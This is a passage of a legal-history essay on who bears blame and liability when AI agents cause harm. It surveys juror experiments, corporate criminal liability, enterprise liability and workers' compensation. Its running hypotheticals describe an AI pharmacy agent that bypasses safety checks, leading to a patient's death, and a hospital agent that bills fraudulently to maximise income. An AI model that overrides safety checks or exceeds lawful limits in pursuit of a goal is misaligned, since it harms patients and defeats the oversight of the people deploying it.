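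Those victims could lose a lot of money. Suppose each defendant owes only its own share of the $100,000. The first juror's verdict awards the author $90,000, of which the deployer owes $55,000. The third juror's verdict awards him $75,000, of which the deployer owes $30,000. If the user has no money, the author collects $30,000 under the third verdict instead of $55,000 under the first, and the deployer has less financial reason to fix its system.

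Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the leakage figures. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts concerned the kidnapping or the diet, where the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm, and a juror could reasonably have assigned the AI's share to someone else. In all four stories, the victim and the user could also have prevented the harm with reasonable effort. The woman in the pharmacy case had no such chance, and jurors might well have found it harder to shift blame onto her. The jurors all had university degrees, and they neither heard from lawyers nor discussed the case with each other.

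### Telling jurors what their verdict costs

In the third phase, the jurors learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would determine payments. Some American rules have a sharp threshold, which Nguyen and colleagues call a liability cliff. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, while a milder rule bars recovery at 50%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything he is owed from any defendant who is at least 1% at fault, which helps if the other defendant cannot pay. A milder version applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

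About two thirds of the jurors learned one of these four rules. The rest learned only rules without a cliff, under which the payment changes with each point of fault. All the jurors then divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. A juror who felt sorry for a victim could see exactly how small a change in the division would save the claim.

Few jurors made that change. They crossed a cliff in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group, and none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. When the rules were analyzed together, knowing about a cliff made jurors about four percentage points more likely to reach a verdict on the victim's side of it. That effect was only just statistically significant, and the true figure could be close to zero.

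None of the few who did cross mentioned the money. One juror raised the deployer's fault in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the text would be safe. Nothing in the story suggested this. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Others had explained their earlier verdicts in detail but gave no explanation for this one.

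The experiment may understate the temptation, because these jurors had already judged each case twice and the survey reminded them of their previous answers, which would encourage them to stay consistent. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue (2012), which found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where doing so bars the claim. That comparison is observational, so other differences between the states might explain it, but real money was at stake in those trials.

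### Paying to punish

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants had to pay to punish someone, whereas blaming someone in a survey costs nothing. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset scheme. Some of these people had read advice, from either a person or GPT-4, that recommended the selfish option or the generous one. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned about these choices. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment, and each point spent took three away from the person who had made the choice.

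Participants spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.3 points if the person had followed selfish advice and about 6 if the person had ignored generous advice. In both cases, it made no real difference whether the advice came from a human or the AI. A quarter of the participants never spent points to punish anyone.

When Leib and colleagues asked about responsibility, participants held a selfish person slightly more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, but they would not pay to act on that difference. It may have been too small to be worth any money. The design may also have hidden it, because only the person who made the choice could lose points, and participants could not punish the adviser or the company that built it. The experiment therefore shows that people are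 about as lenient toward someone who follows a machine's advice as toward someone who follows a human's. It does not show whom participants would have punished if they had had other targets.

In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,559 participants across two studies about punishing the machine itself. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not attribute any mental state to them. They did not believe that such punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let automated agents own assets, without which a machine could not pay a fine.

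### A person, a company or a machine

Danaher's psychological claim depends on people wanting a human culprit, and the experiments on blame don't support this. People blamed the AI in every experiment that let them, and they blamed companies when they heard of something the company had done wrong. Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared a human, a corporation and a robot that made the same decision. Carro and Lagnado report that participants blamed the robot less than the other two, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame for all three as relatively similar. Neither account suggests that the corporation escaped blame because it wasn't human. Lima and three colleagues found in *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023) that people held developers and users responsible together but expected developers to pay more.

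Punishing a machine, however, probably won't satisfy people. The people Lima and colleagues surveyed wanted to punish it but expected to get nothing out of doing so, likely because it seems unable to feel, which is the reason Tang and Gray gave for companies. Unlike a machine, though, a company has money to lose and executives who can represent it.

None of these researchers described a death caused by an AI and then asked people whether they would be satisfied with shutting the system down, convicting the company or imprisoning a manager. For now, the second half of the claim, that a corporate penalty leaves people wanting more, rests mainly on Tang and Gray's experiments and Danaher's example of the bankers. The limited evidence suggests that people can do without an individual culprit if a company has done something blameworthy. In the mock-juror experiment, jurors put more blame on users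 and victims when the law ruled out blaming the AI, and some did so even though they could still blame the company.

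## The 1909 railway case that made American companies punishable

If the public will accept a company as the culprit, criminal law has to be able to convict it, and lawyers long thought that was impossible. The English Chief Justice John Holt is said to have held in 1701 that a corporation could not be indicted, although its members could. William Blackstone took the same view in his *Commentaries*, the standard eighteenth-century account of English law. Lawyers reasoned that a company had no mind to form criminal intent and no body to imprison. Its charter gave it only lawful powers, so an employee who broke the law seemed to be acting for himself. A fine would also fall on shareholders who had done nothing wrong.

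By 1900 the courts had made many exceptions. American states had prosecuted companies for creating nuisances, allowing gambling on their land and working on the Sabbath. Most of these offences required little or no criminal intent. American lawyers usually trace the modern rule, which covers crimes that require intent, to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central R. R. v. United States* (1909).

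### A secret discount on sugar

Federal law required railways to publish their rates and charge every customer the same. In the spring of 1904, the New York Central's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter that a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, would in effect pay 18 cents, because it might otherwise have shipped by water. The shippers paid the full rate and then claimed the difference back as a rebate. One claim, for $1,524.99, covered about three million pounds of sugar.

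A jury convicted the company and Fred Pomeroy, its assistant traffic manager, on six counts. The trial court fined Pomeroy $6,000 and the company $108,000.

The prosecution relied on the Elkins Act of 1903, under which whatever a railway's employees did within the scope of their jobs also counted as the railway's own act. The company argued that Congress had no power to make such a rule. Neither the directors nor the shareholders had approved the rebates, and they could not lawfully have done so. The company also said that the fine took the shareholders' property without a hearing.

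The Court upheld the convictions. Companies were already liable in civil law for their employees' acts, even when the employees acted recklessly or against express orders. Justice Day, who wrote the opinion, described criminal liability as "only a step farther". He quoted a legal treatise that mocked the older view by arguing that if a company can level mountains and run trains, it can also intend to do so. The company had profited from the rebates and could act only through its employees, so he thought the law could attribute their knowledge and purposes to it. He accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes, but thought they could deliberately do what a statute forbids.

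Later federal courts applied the rule to statutes that had no clause like the one in the Elkins Act. In its modern form, it has three elements:

1. An employee or other agent commits the crime, with whatever mental state the crime requires.
2. The agent is acting within the scope of the job.
3. The agent means, at least in part, to benefit the company.

An American company can be convicted of a crime even if the employee who committed it was disobeying orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier with a boycott, although his superiors had told him not to. British courts took a narrower approach and generally looked for a guilty person near the top of the company.

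### Why Congress added the company

Many Americans were angry with the railways and the large industrial trusts, which made it easier to pass laws against them. But the Court gave a practical reason for the Elkins Act. It said earlier laws against rebates had failed because they punished only individuals while the companies kept the benefit. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, had reported the problem more than once. Many railways welcomed the Act because large shippers had been forcing them to give discounts.

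This is nearly the reverse of what Danaher predicts. The old rules already covered individuals with guilty minds, and Congress made companies punishable too because punishing those individuals had not worked. The Elkins Act even abolished imprisonment for rebating, though Congress restored it in 1906.

Public anger had a clearer effect after a disaster in the same year as the sugar rebates. In June 1904 the *General Slocum*, a New York excursion steamer with rotten life preservers, caught fire, and more than a thousand people died. A federal grand jury indicted the captain, officers of the company that owned the ship, and government inspectors. A jury convicted only the captain, William Van Schaick, the man nearest the accident, and he received ten years in prison. The rule on companies came from the railway case, a dispute over sugar freight that the Supreme Court heard in December 1908.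 In that case, the government's lawyers cited a ruling from the *Slocum* prosecution as authority for charging companies with crimes.

The rebates in the railway case harmed rival traders but endangered nobody, so the case provides no evidence about safety. Prosecutors have since used the rule against companies whose products or pollution killed people, and scholars still dispute how well such punishment works as a deterrent.

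### Managers who did not know

American law also has a way to convict an executive who lacked a guilty mind. It grew out of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed after a harm much like the ones that worry writers on AI. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. The law did not then require safety testing. Prosecutors could charge the firm only with mislabelling, for calling the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. The owner denied responsibility, saying that nobody could have foreseen the result. Congress responded mainly by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

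The new Act made it a crime to ship adulterated or mislabelled drugs, whether or not the shipper knew about the fault. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the jury convicted Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that repackaged other firms' drugs, but could not agree about the company itself. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on a man who did not know he was doing wrong, but he thought Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who could at least find out about the danger rather than on customers who could not.

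*United States v. Park* (1975) tested the rule on a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff, who told him that the manager in charge was dealing with it, but a second inspection found more signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, lost, and paid a fine of $250. The Supreme Court restored his conviction after an appeals court had overturned it, and set out what prosecutors must show under what lawyers call the responsible corporate officer doctrine:

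- somebody in the company broke the statute;
- the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it;
- he failed to do so.

An executive can avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Not knowing about it or having delegated the job is not a defense.

The doctrine resembles the command responsibility that Danaher considered for robots, and American courts have kept it narrow. It applies mainly to food, drugs and a few other areas of public health, and a first offence is normally a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. Judges are uneasy about imposing even that. In 2016 a divided appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak, but the judges disagreed about whether prison required proof that the two men had been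 negligent. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' briefings, cites other courts that have ruled out prison for people whose only connection with a crime was their position. Business lawyers also have a broader complaint, included in FindLaw's *Commerce & Federal Criminal Law*, that much of the criminal law on business now punishes what are really regulatory breaches.

The doctrine is attractive for AI cases because prosecutors need not prove what the executive knew about the system. The Mondaq article suggests that legislatures could extend it to companies that use AI agents. Under such a law, the pharmacy chain's head of operations could be guilty because she had the authority to stop the agent from bypassing safety checks but did not do so. She would be a real individual culprit, but on retributive grounds she might deserve little or no punishment. A fine like Park's would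 do little to satisfy a family that wanted someone in prison, and a long sentence would make her a scapegoat.

### Banks that paid and bankers who stayed free

The strongest recent demand to punish individuals followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid heavily over the mortgage securities they had sold before the crash, with Bank of America alone agreeing to pay $16.65 billion in 2014. Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who had hidden losses on mortgage bonds, was the only senior Wall Street executive to go to prison. Prosecutors also jailed dozens of little-known bankers from smaller institutions.

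Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, gave the complaint its best-known form in a 2014 essay in the *New York Review of Books*. He noted that prosecutors had convicted more than 800 people after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, including some at the top. He did not claim to know that senior bankers had committed fraud this time, but he rejected the Justice Department's explanation that intent was too hard to prove. The law, he argued, lets a jury infer knowledge from wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. He also blamed a habit of pursuing companies instead of people that had grown over thirty years. Companies settle quickly, while a case against an executive takes years and may fail.

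Officials answered that greed and bad judgment are not crimes, and that those who made the worst decisions had often relied on lawyers, accountants and rating agencies. If the officials were right, the crisis left a retribution gap of the kind Danaher describes, but if Rakoff was right, there were culprits and prosecutors did not look hard enough. The public would have been about as angry in either case, so its anger isn't evidence for either view. It is evidence against one optimistic reading of the blame experiments, that people are content once a guilty company has paid.

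The figures partly support the complaint. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied about 300 agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which federal prosecutors agreed to drop charges against a company, or not to bring them, if it paid and reformed. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in only about a third of these cases, just over 400 people, most of them well below the top. Some of the other companies may have had no employee whose guilt a prosecutor could prove. Still, each had accepted a penalty for conduct that, under the 1909 rule, was a crime by the company only if an employee was guilty.

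In September 2015, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates sent prosecutors a memorandum on individual accountability that set three main rules. A company would get no credit for cooperating unless it handed over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved. Prosecutors had to focus on individuals from the start of an investigation, and they could not settle with a company without a plan for resolving the cases against its staff. Yates argued that prosecuting individuals deters wrongdoing and promotes public confidence in the justice system. Danaher expects unanswered demands for punishment to erode that confidence.

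The memorandum changed what prosecutors looked for but not the crimes themselves, so prosecutors still had to prove a guilty mind. Britain went further with a 2013 Act that made it a crime for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision. This gives some support to the political claim, because frustrated demand for individuals to blame helped produce a new offence aimed at them. Neither measure did much by itself to make banks safer. Most of the improvement came from rules requiring banks to hold more capital, which legislators and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic introduced without needing to find anyone guilty.

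### Leniency for companies in exchange for people

The first Trump administration relaxed the Yates rules in 2018, so companies had to identify only people who were substantially involved. The Biden administration restored the stricter version in 2021. In March 2026, the Department of Justice issued its first corporate crime policy that covers all criminal cases except antitrust. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and corrects the problem. Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, said the purpose of these incentives was to "hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". A company that wants full credit must provide all relevant facts about the individuals involved, according to *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

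A company that cooperates but reports too late still gets fairly favorable terms. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*, these are an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years, no outside monitor, and a 50% to 75% cut in the penalty. The policy offers nothing to individuals.

On paper, then, the Department has accepted the public's preference for human culprits and uses leniency towards companies to obtain them, but there is less sign of this in practice. *Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026) argues that prosecutions of executives are falling along with convictions of companies. The newsletter has a clear political slant, but one of its examples is useful. In June 2026, Alibaba and its American payment processor agreed to pay a combined $600 million over illegal drugs and pill presses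 sold on Alibaba's sites. Prosecutors agreed not to prosecute either company and announced no case against any individual. In November, CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported that observers saw a pattern in which Stanley Woodward, the Department's third-ranking official, intervened in pending criminal cases against companies. If prosecutors are lenient towards companies and also charge no individuals, the policy gives the public neither a corporate nor a human culprit.

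### When the employee is software

The 1909 rule transfers an employee's guilt to the company, so it applies only if an employee is guilty. The Mondaq article shows how an AI agent can cause harm without any employee meeting that condition. A struggling hospital tells an agent to maximise its income without violating the law, and after some months the agent starts using false billing codes that overcharge the government. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully". No human at the hospital did, and a federal appeals court has held that a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. The staff may have been negligent in not noticing, but negligence is not enough for this crime.

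Some courts have combined what several employees knew and treated the company as knowing all of it, even when no single employee did. This approach doesn't help with the hospital, where none of the people knew any part of the fraud.

The Department of Justice (2026) addressed such cases in guidance to prosecutors on 3 December. As Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the use of AI does not change the elements of any offence. Unexpected behaviour by a system is not enough by itself to make anyone guilty, but people can't escape guilt by handing a task to AI. Prosecutors must still find responsible people who took part with the required mental state, which can include wilful blindness where the offence allows it. Under most statutes, a company's poor controls do not prove a guilty mind. The guidance also directs prosecutors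 to ask whether the company kept records that let them reconstruct what people told the system and what it did.

In the pharmacy case, prosecutors would therefore concentrate on the forty overridden warnings. If a manager had seen the pattern and chosen not to ask how the agent would respond to it, they might try to argue wilful blindness. If nobody had noticed, no one would have had a guilty mind, so federal criminal law probably could not punish any employee or the chain itself. The guidance creates no new duties. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, notes that the administration faces a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its reluctance to regulate AI, but this has not so far changed the rule about guilty minds.

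Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed two ways for the law to treat a company's algorithms more like its employees. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful man who relies on it as others rely on memory. Diamantis thinks a company's algorithms can likewise be part of its mind if they do the work that employees' thinking used to do. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes more simply that a company should count as an algorithm's employer if it has substantial control over the algorithm and draws substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for what the algorithm did as if a human employee had done it. He warns that without such a rule, companies can reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

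Diamantis's rule would close the hospital's loophole. An employee who knowingly entered false codes to raise income would be guilty of fraud, so the hospital would be guilty too. The pharmacy case is harder because the agent bypassed the check on good evidence that it was faulty, and a human assistant who reasoned the same way might have been careless without being criminal. The rule would help the woman's family sue the chain, but it might not produce a conviction. It also leaves open which company employs the agent, since the chain sets the agent's tasks and the developer shaped its behavior.

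A court would also need a way to decide what the software knew or intended. The Mondaq article calls this close to impossible, because nobody can identify an intention by examining the system's inner workings. That seems too pessimistic for agents that leave detailed logs, and juries already infer human intentions from conduct. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom the article cites, would avoid the question. They argue that because AI agents have no intentions, courts should judge the companies that use them by objective standards such as negligence or strict liability. Their approach is easier to apply and would get victims paid, but for serious crimes it would drop the requirement of a guilty mind, which makes a conviction feel deserved.

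Even if Diamantis's proposal became law and a company could be guilty without a guilty employee, the Department's current policy would fit such a company badly, because a firm earns leniency by identifying the people involved. In the pharmacy case, the easiest person to identify is the pharmacist who told the agent to clear the backlog.

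## Workers' compensation: when the law stopped asking who was at fault

American prosecutors still need a guilty employee before they can convict a company. But within a few years of the 1909 railway case, states were removing fault from the law on workplace injuries. Workers' compensation, the main precedent for settling harm without a culprit, requires employers to pay for those injuries whether or not anyone was to blame.

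### Suing an employer in 1900

Under the old rules, an injured worker had to prove that the employer's negligence had caused the accident. Even then, the employer could defeat the claim with any of three defenses. Assumption of risk meant that a steeplejack who fell would probably get nothing, because he had accepted the ordinary dangers of his trade. The fellow servant rule defeated a miner's claim if a workmate had propped the roof badly. Contributory negligence defeated the claim of a motorman who crashed after taking a bend too fast.

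Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, gave the best-known defence of these rules in 1842, when a railway engineer sued over a derailment that a careless switchman had caused. Shaw reasoned that workers were better placed than employers to prevent accidents, and that their wages already reflected the danger. Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* connects this reasoning with a time when skilled workers largely decided how to do their own jobs. The reasoning became less convincing as managers took over those decisions.

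Few cases reached a court, because a lawsuit could take four years, the witnesses usually worked for the employer, and a widow needed money at once. In Minnesota, 89% of fatal accident cases ended without court involvement. In *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) compiled surveys of what employers paid the families of men killed at work. The share of families who received nothing ranged from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois, and averaged a little over 40%. Including those families, the average payment was about 56% of one year's earnings.

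A strict application of the law might have given them even less. In the surveys of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were negligent in fewer than half of cases, and in one survey in almost none. So some employers probably paid when a court would have found no negligence, while others paid nothing to families with good claims. Although the law made payment depend on fault, in practice it also depended a good deal on who could afford to wait.

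### A court defeat and a factory fire

In 1910, New York passed the first modern American law to compensate workers without regard to fault. It covered a few especially dangerous occupations and followed an English Act of 1897. Employers had to pay for injuries from the necessary risks of the job, unless the worker was guilty of serious and wilful misconduct. The state commission that proposed the law called the old system wasteful and uncertain, and hoped the new one would reduce hostility between workers and employers.

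The state's highest court struck the law down on 24 March 1911. Judge Werner (1911), in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co*, conceded that the economic arguments were strong and that reform was desirable. But he held that making a blameless employer pay took the employer's property without due process of law. He asked why a legislature that could do that could not also order a rich man to share his wealth with a poor neighbour. Reformers would have to persuade the people to change the constitution.

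The next day, fire broke out at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory, on the top three floors of a Manhattan building, and killed 146 people, most of them young women. Survivors described doors that would not open. New Yorkers blamed lax building inspection, weak fire rules and a corrupt insurance trade, but according to *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire* (Murray, 2023), they were angriest with the factory's owners, Isaac Harris and Max Blanck.

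Prosecutors had a promising case against the two owners. Locking a factory door during working hours was a misdemeanour, and anyone who killed a person while committing a misdemeanour was guilty of first-degree manslaughter. At the trial over the death of one worker, Margaret Schwartz, the judge told the jurors they could convict only if the owners had known the door was locked. According to a contemporary account reproduced by UMBC, a Maryland university, he added that a charge of the misdemeanour alone might not have required such knowledge.

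The jury acquitted both men in December 1911. One juror said later that he believed someone had locked the door but could not find that the owners knew it was locked. A man whose sister had died in the fire shouted "Murderers!" at them in the street, and the *New York Tribune* protested the conclusion that the slaughter was "no one's fault". Prosecutors brought a second case over another victim's death, but a second judge ordered an acquittal because the law forbids trying anyone twice for the same offence.

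The families got little more from the civil courts. They filed 23 suits claiming about $500,000 in total, and settled for $75 for each life lost. The owners received about $400 per victim from their insurance. In 1913, a court fined Blanck $20 for locking a factory door again.

The public therefore blamed specific people, whom the existing rules barely penalized. Harris and Blanck may well have deserved punishment, so this was not clearly a retribution gap of the kind Danaher describes. The prosecution failed to prove what the two men knew, and prosecutors feared the same failure with senior bankers after 2008.

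New York set up its Factory Investigating Commission in June 1911, when Harris and Blanck were still awaiting trial. That timing doesn't fit well with Murray's explanation that the reforms came about because the authorities were unable to hold anyone accountable. Grief and anger over the deaths were evidently enough to start the commission, though the acquittal may have helped its proposals become law. The commission's staff investigated 3,385 workplaces, and in 1913 the legislature adopted a number of its recommendations, including new rules on fire prevention, safety and health.

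The fire also can't explain why lawmakers wanted compensation without fault, since New York had enacted it the year before. The fire may have helped revive the idea. In November 1913, the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment permitting such laws, and the legislature passed a broader compensation law the next month.

### Certain payment for a limited sum

Under workers' compensation, an injured worker no longer has to prove negligence, and the employer loses the three defences it had under the old rules. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue for full damages and accepts a fixed share of lost wages. The employer pays even for accidents that care could not have prevented, but knows roughly what each will cost.

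Under New Jersey's 1911 law, which many states copied, the family of a man killed at work received 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. For a worker on the average wage of $14.83 a week, that came to $6.67 a week for nearly six years. At the time of his death, those payments were worth about two and a half years' income. Across the states, the value ranged from about two years' income to more than five.

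Most states adopted the system before anyone knew whether the federal Constitution allowed it, and 43 had it by 1921. Many of the early laws avoided the problem in *Ives* by letting employers choose whether to join. Those who refused usually lost the three defences if a worker sued, which made refusal expensive.

Jacob White, a night watchman for the New York Central, the railway from the 1909 criminal case, died in an accident at work in September 1914. He had been guarding building materials for a new station. New York's compensation commission made an award to his widow, and the railway argued that the Constitution barred the state from making it pay without proof of fault. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1917.

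Justice Pitney, who wrote the opinion, treated the loss of a worker's earning power as a business expense, like repairing a broken machine. The loss had to fall on someone, and it was the same for the family whether its cause was "culpable or innocent". He also pointed out that innkeepers and the owners of dangerous animals had long been liable without fault.

Pitney's opinion relies on the relationship between employer and worker. He described them as partners in a venture both knew to be dangerous, and he expected wages to adjust to the new rules. That part of the argument would not apply to the woman in the pharmacy case, who had not agreed to any such venture and was paid no wage for the risk. A legislature could still promise her family a fixed payment, but it would need another reason to take away their right to sue.

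### Who supported the change

Progressive reformers campaigned for workers' compensation, and *The adoption of workers' compensation in the United States, 1900-1930* describes how workers, employers and insurers, who all expected to gain, helped them win it. Employers wanted less uncertainty and lower administrative costs, and they could recover part of the expense by paying lower wages. Workers expected higher payments and better protection against accidents, and insurers expected to cover more accidents.

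Unions first tried to improve the negligence system by removing employers' defences. They turned to compensation around 1910, when disputes over accidents had become a serious problem for employers too. In a statistical study, Kantor and Fishback found that the severity of this liability crisis was an important influence on when states adopted the new laws. Unions and employers agreed less about the size of the payments. According to *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930*, employers in dangerous industries succeeded in limiting them, while organised labour helped to raise them.

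Witt doubts that businesses were mainly trying to control their costs. Insurers in New York expected the 1910 law to make accidents more expensive for employers, and one, Aetna, announced a 50% rise in its rates. Employers could already buy insurance that replaced unpredictable losses with a regular premium. Witt thinks the critical factor was a new ambition to put managers in charge of every detail of production, which the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted as scientific management. If managers controlled the work, it seemed natural that the firm should pay for its accidents. A Baltimore lawyer, J. Walter Lord, argued that an employer's liability should rest on his responsible connection with whatever caused the injury, even if he was not at fault.

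The two explanations are compatible, since a firm might accept a higher average cost in return for predictable bills and more control over its workforce. A wish to punish employers plays little part in either, and the New York commission hoped to reduce the hostility that lawsuits caused. American law on workplace accidents changed completely within about a decade, apparently mainly because the old system did a poor job of compensating workers. This is a problem for the political claim that an unmet demand for blame changes the rules.

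### Safer factories and more dangerous mines

Neither court thought the compensation laws were directly about safety. Judge Werner complained that the 1910 law did nothing to protect workers' health or safety, and Justice Pitney assumed that other laws would deal with prevention. But reformers expected employers who had to pay for every accident to prevent more of them, especially because insurers charged dangerous workplaces somewhat higher premiums.

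But a worker who is sure of compensation also has less financial reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether employers or workers change their behaviour more. Fishback and Kantor report in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000) that this differed between industries.

| Study | Deaths examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
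| Chelius (1976) | Machinery accidents in 26 states, 1900–1940 | Deaths fell |
| Buffum (1992) | The same data, with more controls | Deaths fell in some versions, with no clear effect in others |
| Fishback (1987, 1992) | Coal mining in 23 states, 1903–1930 | Deaths rose by 28% |
| Buffum (1992) | Coal mining, slightly different sample | Deaths rose by 19% |

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on the machines, and a foreman could watch sixty men from a catwalk. Coal miners worked alone in distant parts of the mine and were paid by the ton. Some put off propping the roof to finish loading a car, and more were willing to take that risk once they knew an injury would be compensated. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to hire enough supervisors to prevent them.

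This explanation is plausible but disputed. *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, Social History Portal's review of Fishback and Kantor's book, mentions other possible causes of the coal deaths: bad mining practices that spread during the First World War and the arrival of new machinery. The reviewer also doubts that railways became safer because their staff were easy to supervise, since train crews were notoriously hard to watch. Surprise checks and better signals helped make railways safer.

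Later evidence is more favourable to compensation. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal figures on deaths at work. They estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20% if workers' compensation did not exist. They relied on a statistical model because there was no comparable group of workers without the system. The evidence on lesser injuries is less favourable. Most modern studies find that higher benefits go with more reported injuries, though some of the increase may be due to better reporting.

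The mining studies are less discouraging for AI than they look. Miners could prevent roof falls more easily than their employers could, but a patient collecting a prescription can do almost nothing to stop an agent from bypassing a safety check. If the pharmacy chain or the developer had to pay for every such death, patients would have few precautions to drop. The company's incentive to prevent deaths would still depend on whether insurers charged more for dangerous systems.

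### From injured workers to injured customers

Workers' compensation is based on enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the cost of the accidents its activity produces, whether or not it was at fault. *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) traces this idea to the early 1900s and describes its growing influence through most of the century. Its most important extension was to defective products.

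Customers had long faced obstacles much like those workers had faced. The legal scholar Pushaw explains that only someone who had bought the product directly from the seller could sue for breach of an implied promise of quality, and the seller could disclaim that promise. Anyone else generally had to prove negligence, which was hard when the maker controlled the factory and the evidence.

Roger Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, argued for a different rule in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). A bottle of Coca-Cola had exploded in the hand of a waitress, Gladys Escola. The majority upheld her damages, holding that the jury could infer negligence from the explosion itself. Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should admit that negligence was not the real reason for it. He wanted manufacturers to be liable for any injury caused by a defect in a product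 they sold knowing that customers would not inspect it. He argued that manufacturers were best placed to reduce the danger, and that they could insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost among all their customers, while the same cost could ruin an injured person.

Nineteen years later, Traynor's view became California law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit the man using it in the forehead. Traynor now wrote for the whole court, which held the manufacturer strictly liable. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published a similar rule in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The rule made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken every possible care. Most states soon adopted some version of it.

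George Priest, a Yale law professor, wrote the best-known history of this change, *The Invention of Enterprise Liability* (1985). He credited it largely to three scholars. Fleming James argued that companies could spread losses that would ruin an individual. Friedrich Kessler argued that customers had no real power to bargain over standard contracts. William Prosser helped turn such ideas into the rule in the *Restatement*. Critics replied that Priest had exaggerated the influence of a few professors and neglected practising lawyers and wider political movements. In both accounts, scholars, judges and lawyers were mainly responsible for the change, and there was no public campaign to punish a particular manufacturer.

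Priest also regarded the commitment to enterprise liability as a serious mistake, as Keating (2017) notes in *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability*. In later work he argued that the drafters of section 402A were thinking of manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch, and did not foresee that courts would apply it to designs and warnings. A cracked bottle is easy to identify by comparing it with the others. To decide whether a whole design is defective, courts usually ask whether a safer one was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. The difference matters for software because every copy normally has the same flaw.

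### What happened to the demand for blame

Workers' compensation took most accidents at work out of the courts. A bereaved family could no longer use a lawsuit to show that the employer was at fault, and could not win punitive damages, except in some states if the employer had injured the worker deliberately. The system has lasted for more than a century, which suggests that people can accept payment for ordinary accidents without anyone being found at fault. But this is weak evidence that they were satisfied, because the law gave most of them no other choice.

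People still wanted punishment after a disaster with an obvious wrongdoer. In 1991, 25 people died in a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina. Workers found exits locked, as they had at the Triangle factory. The state had had workers' compensation for six decades, but prosecutors still charged the plant's owner, Emmett Roe. He pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter, was sentenced to nearly twenty years in prison, and served less than five.

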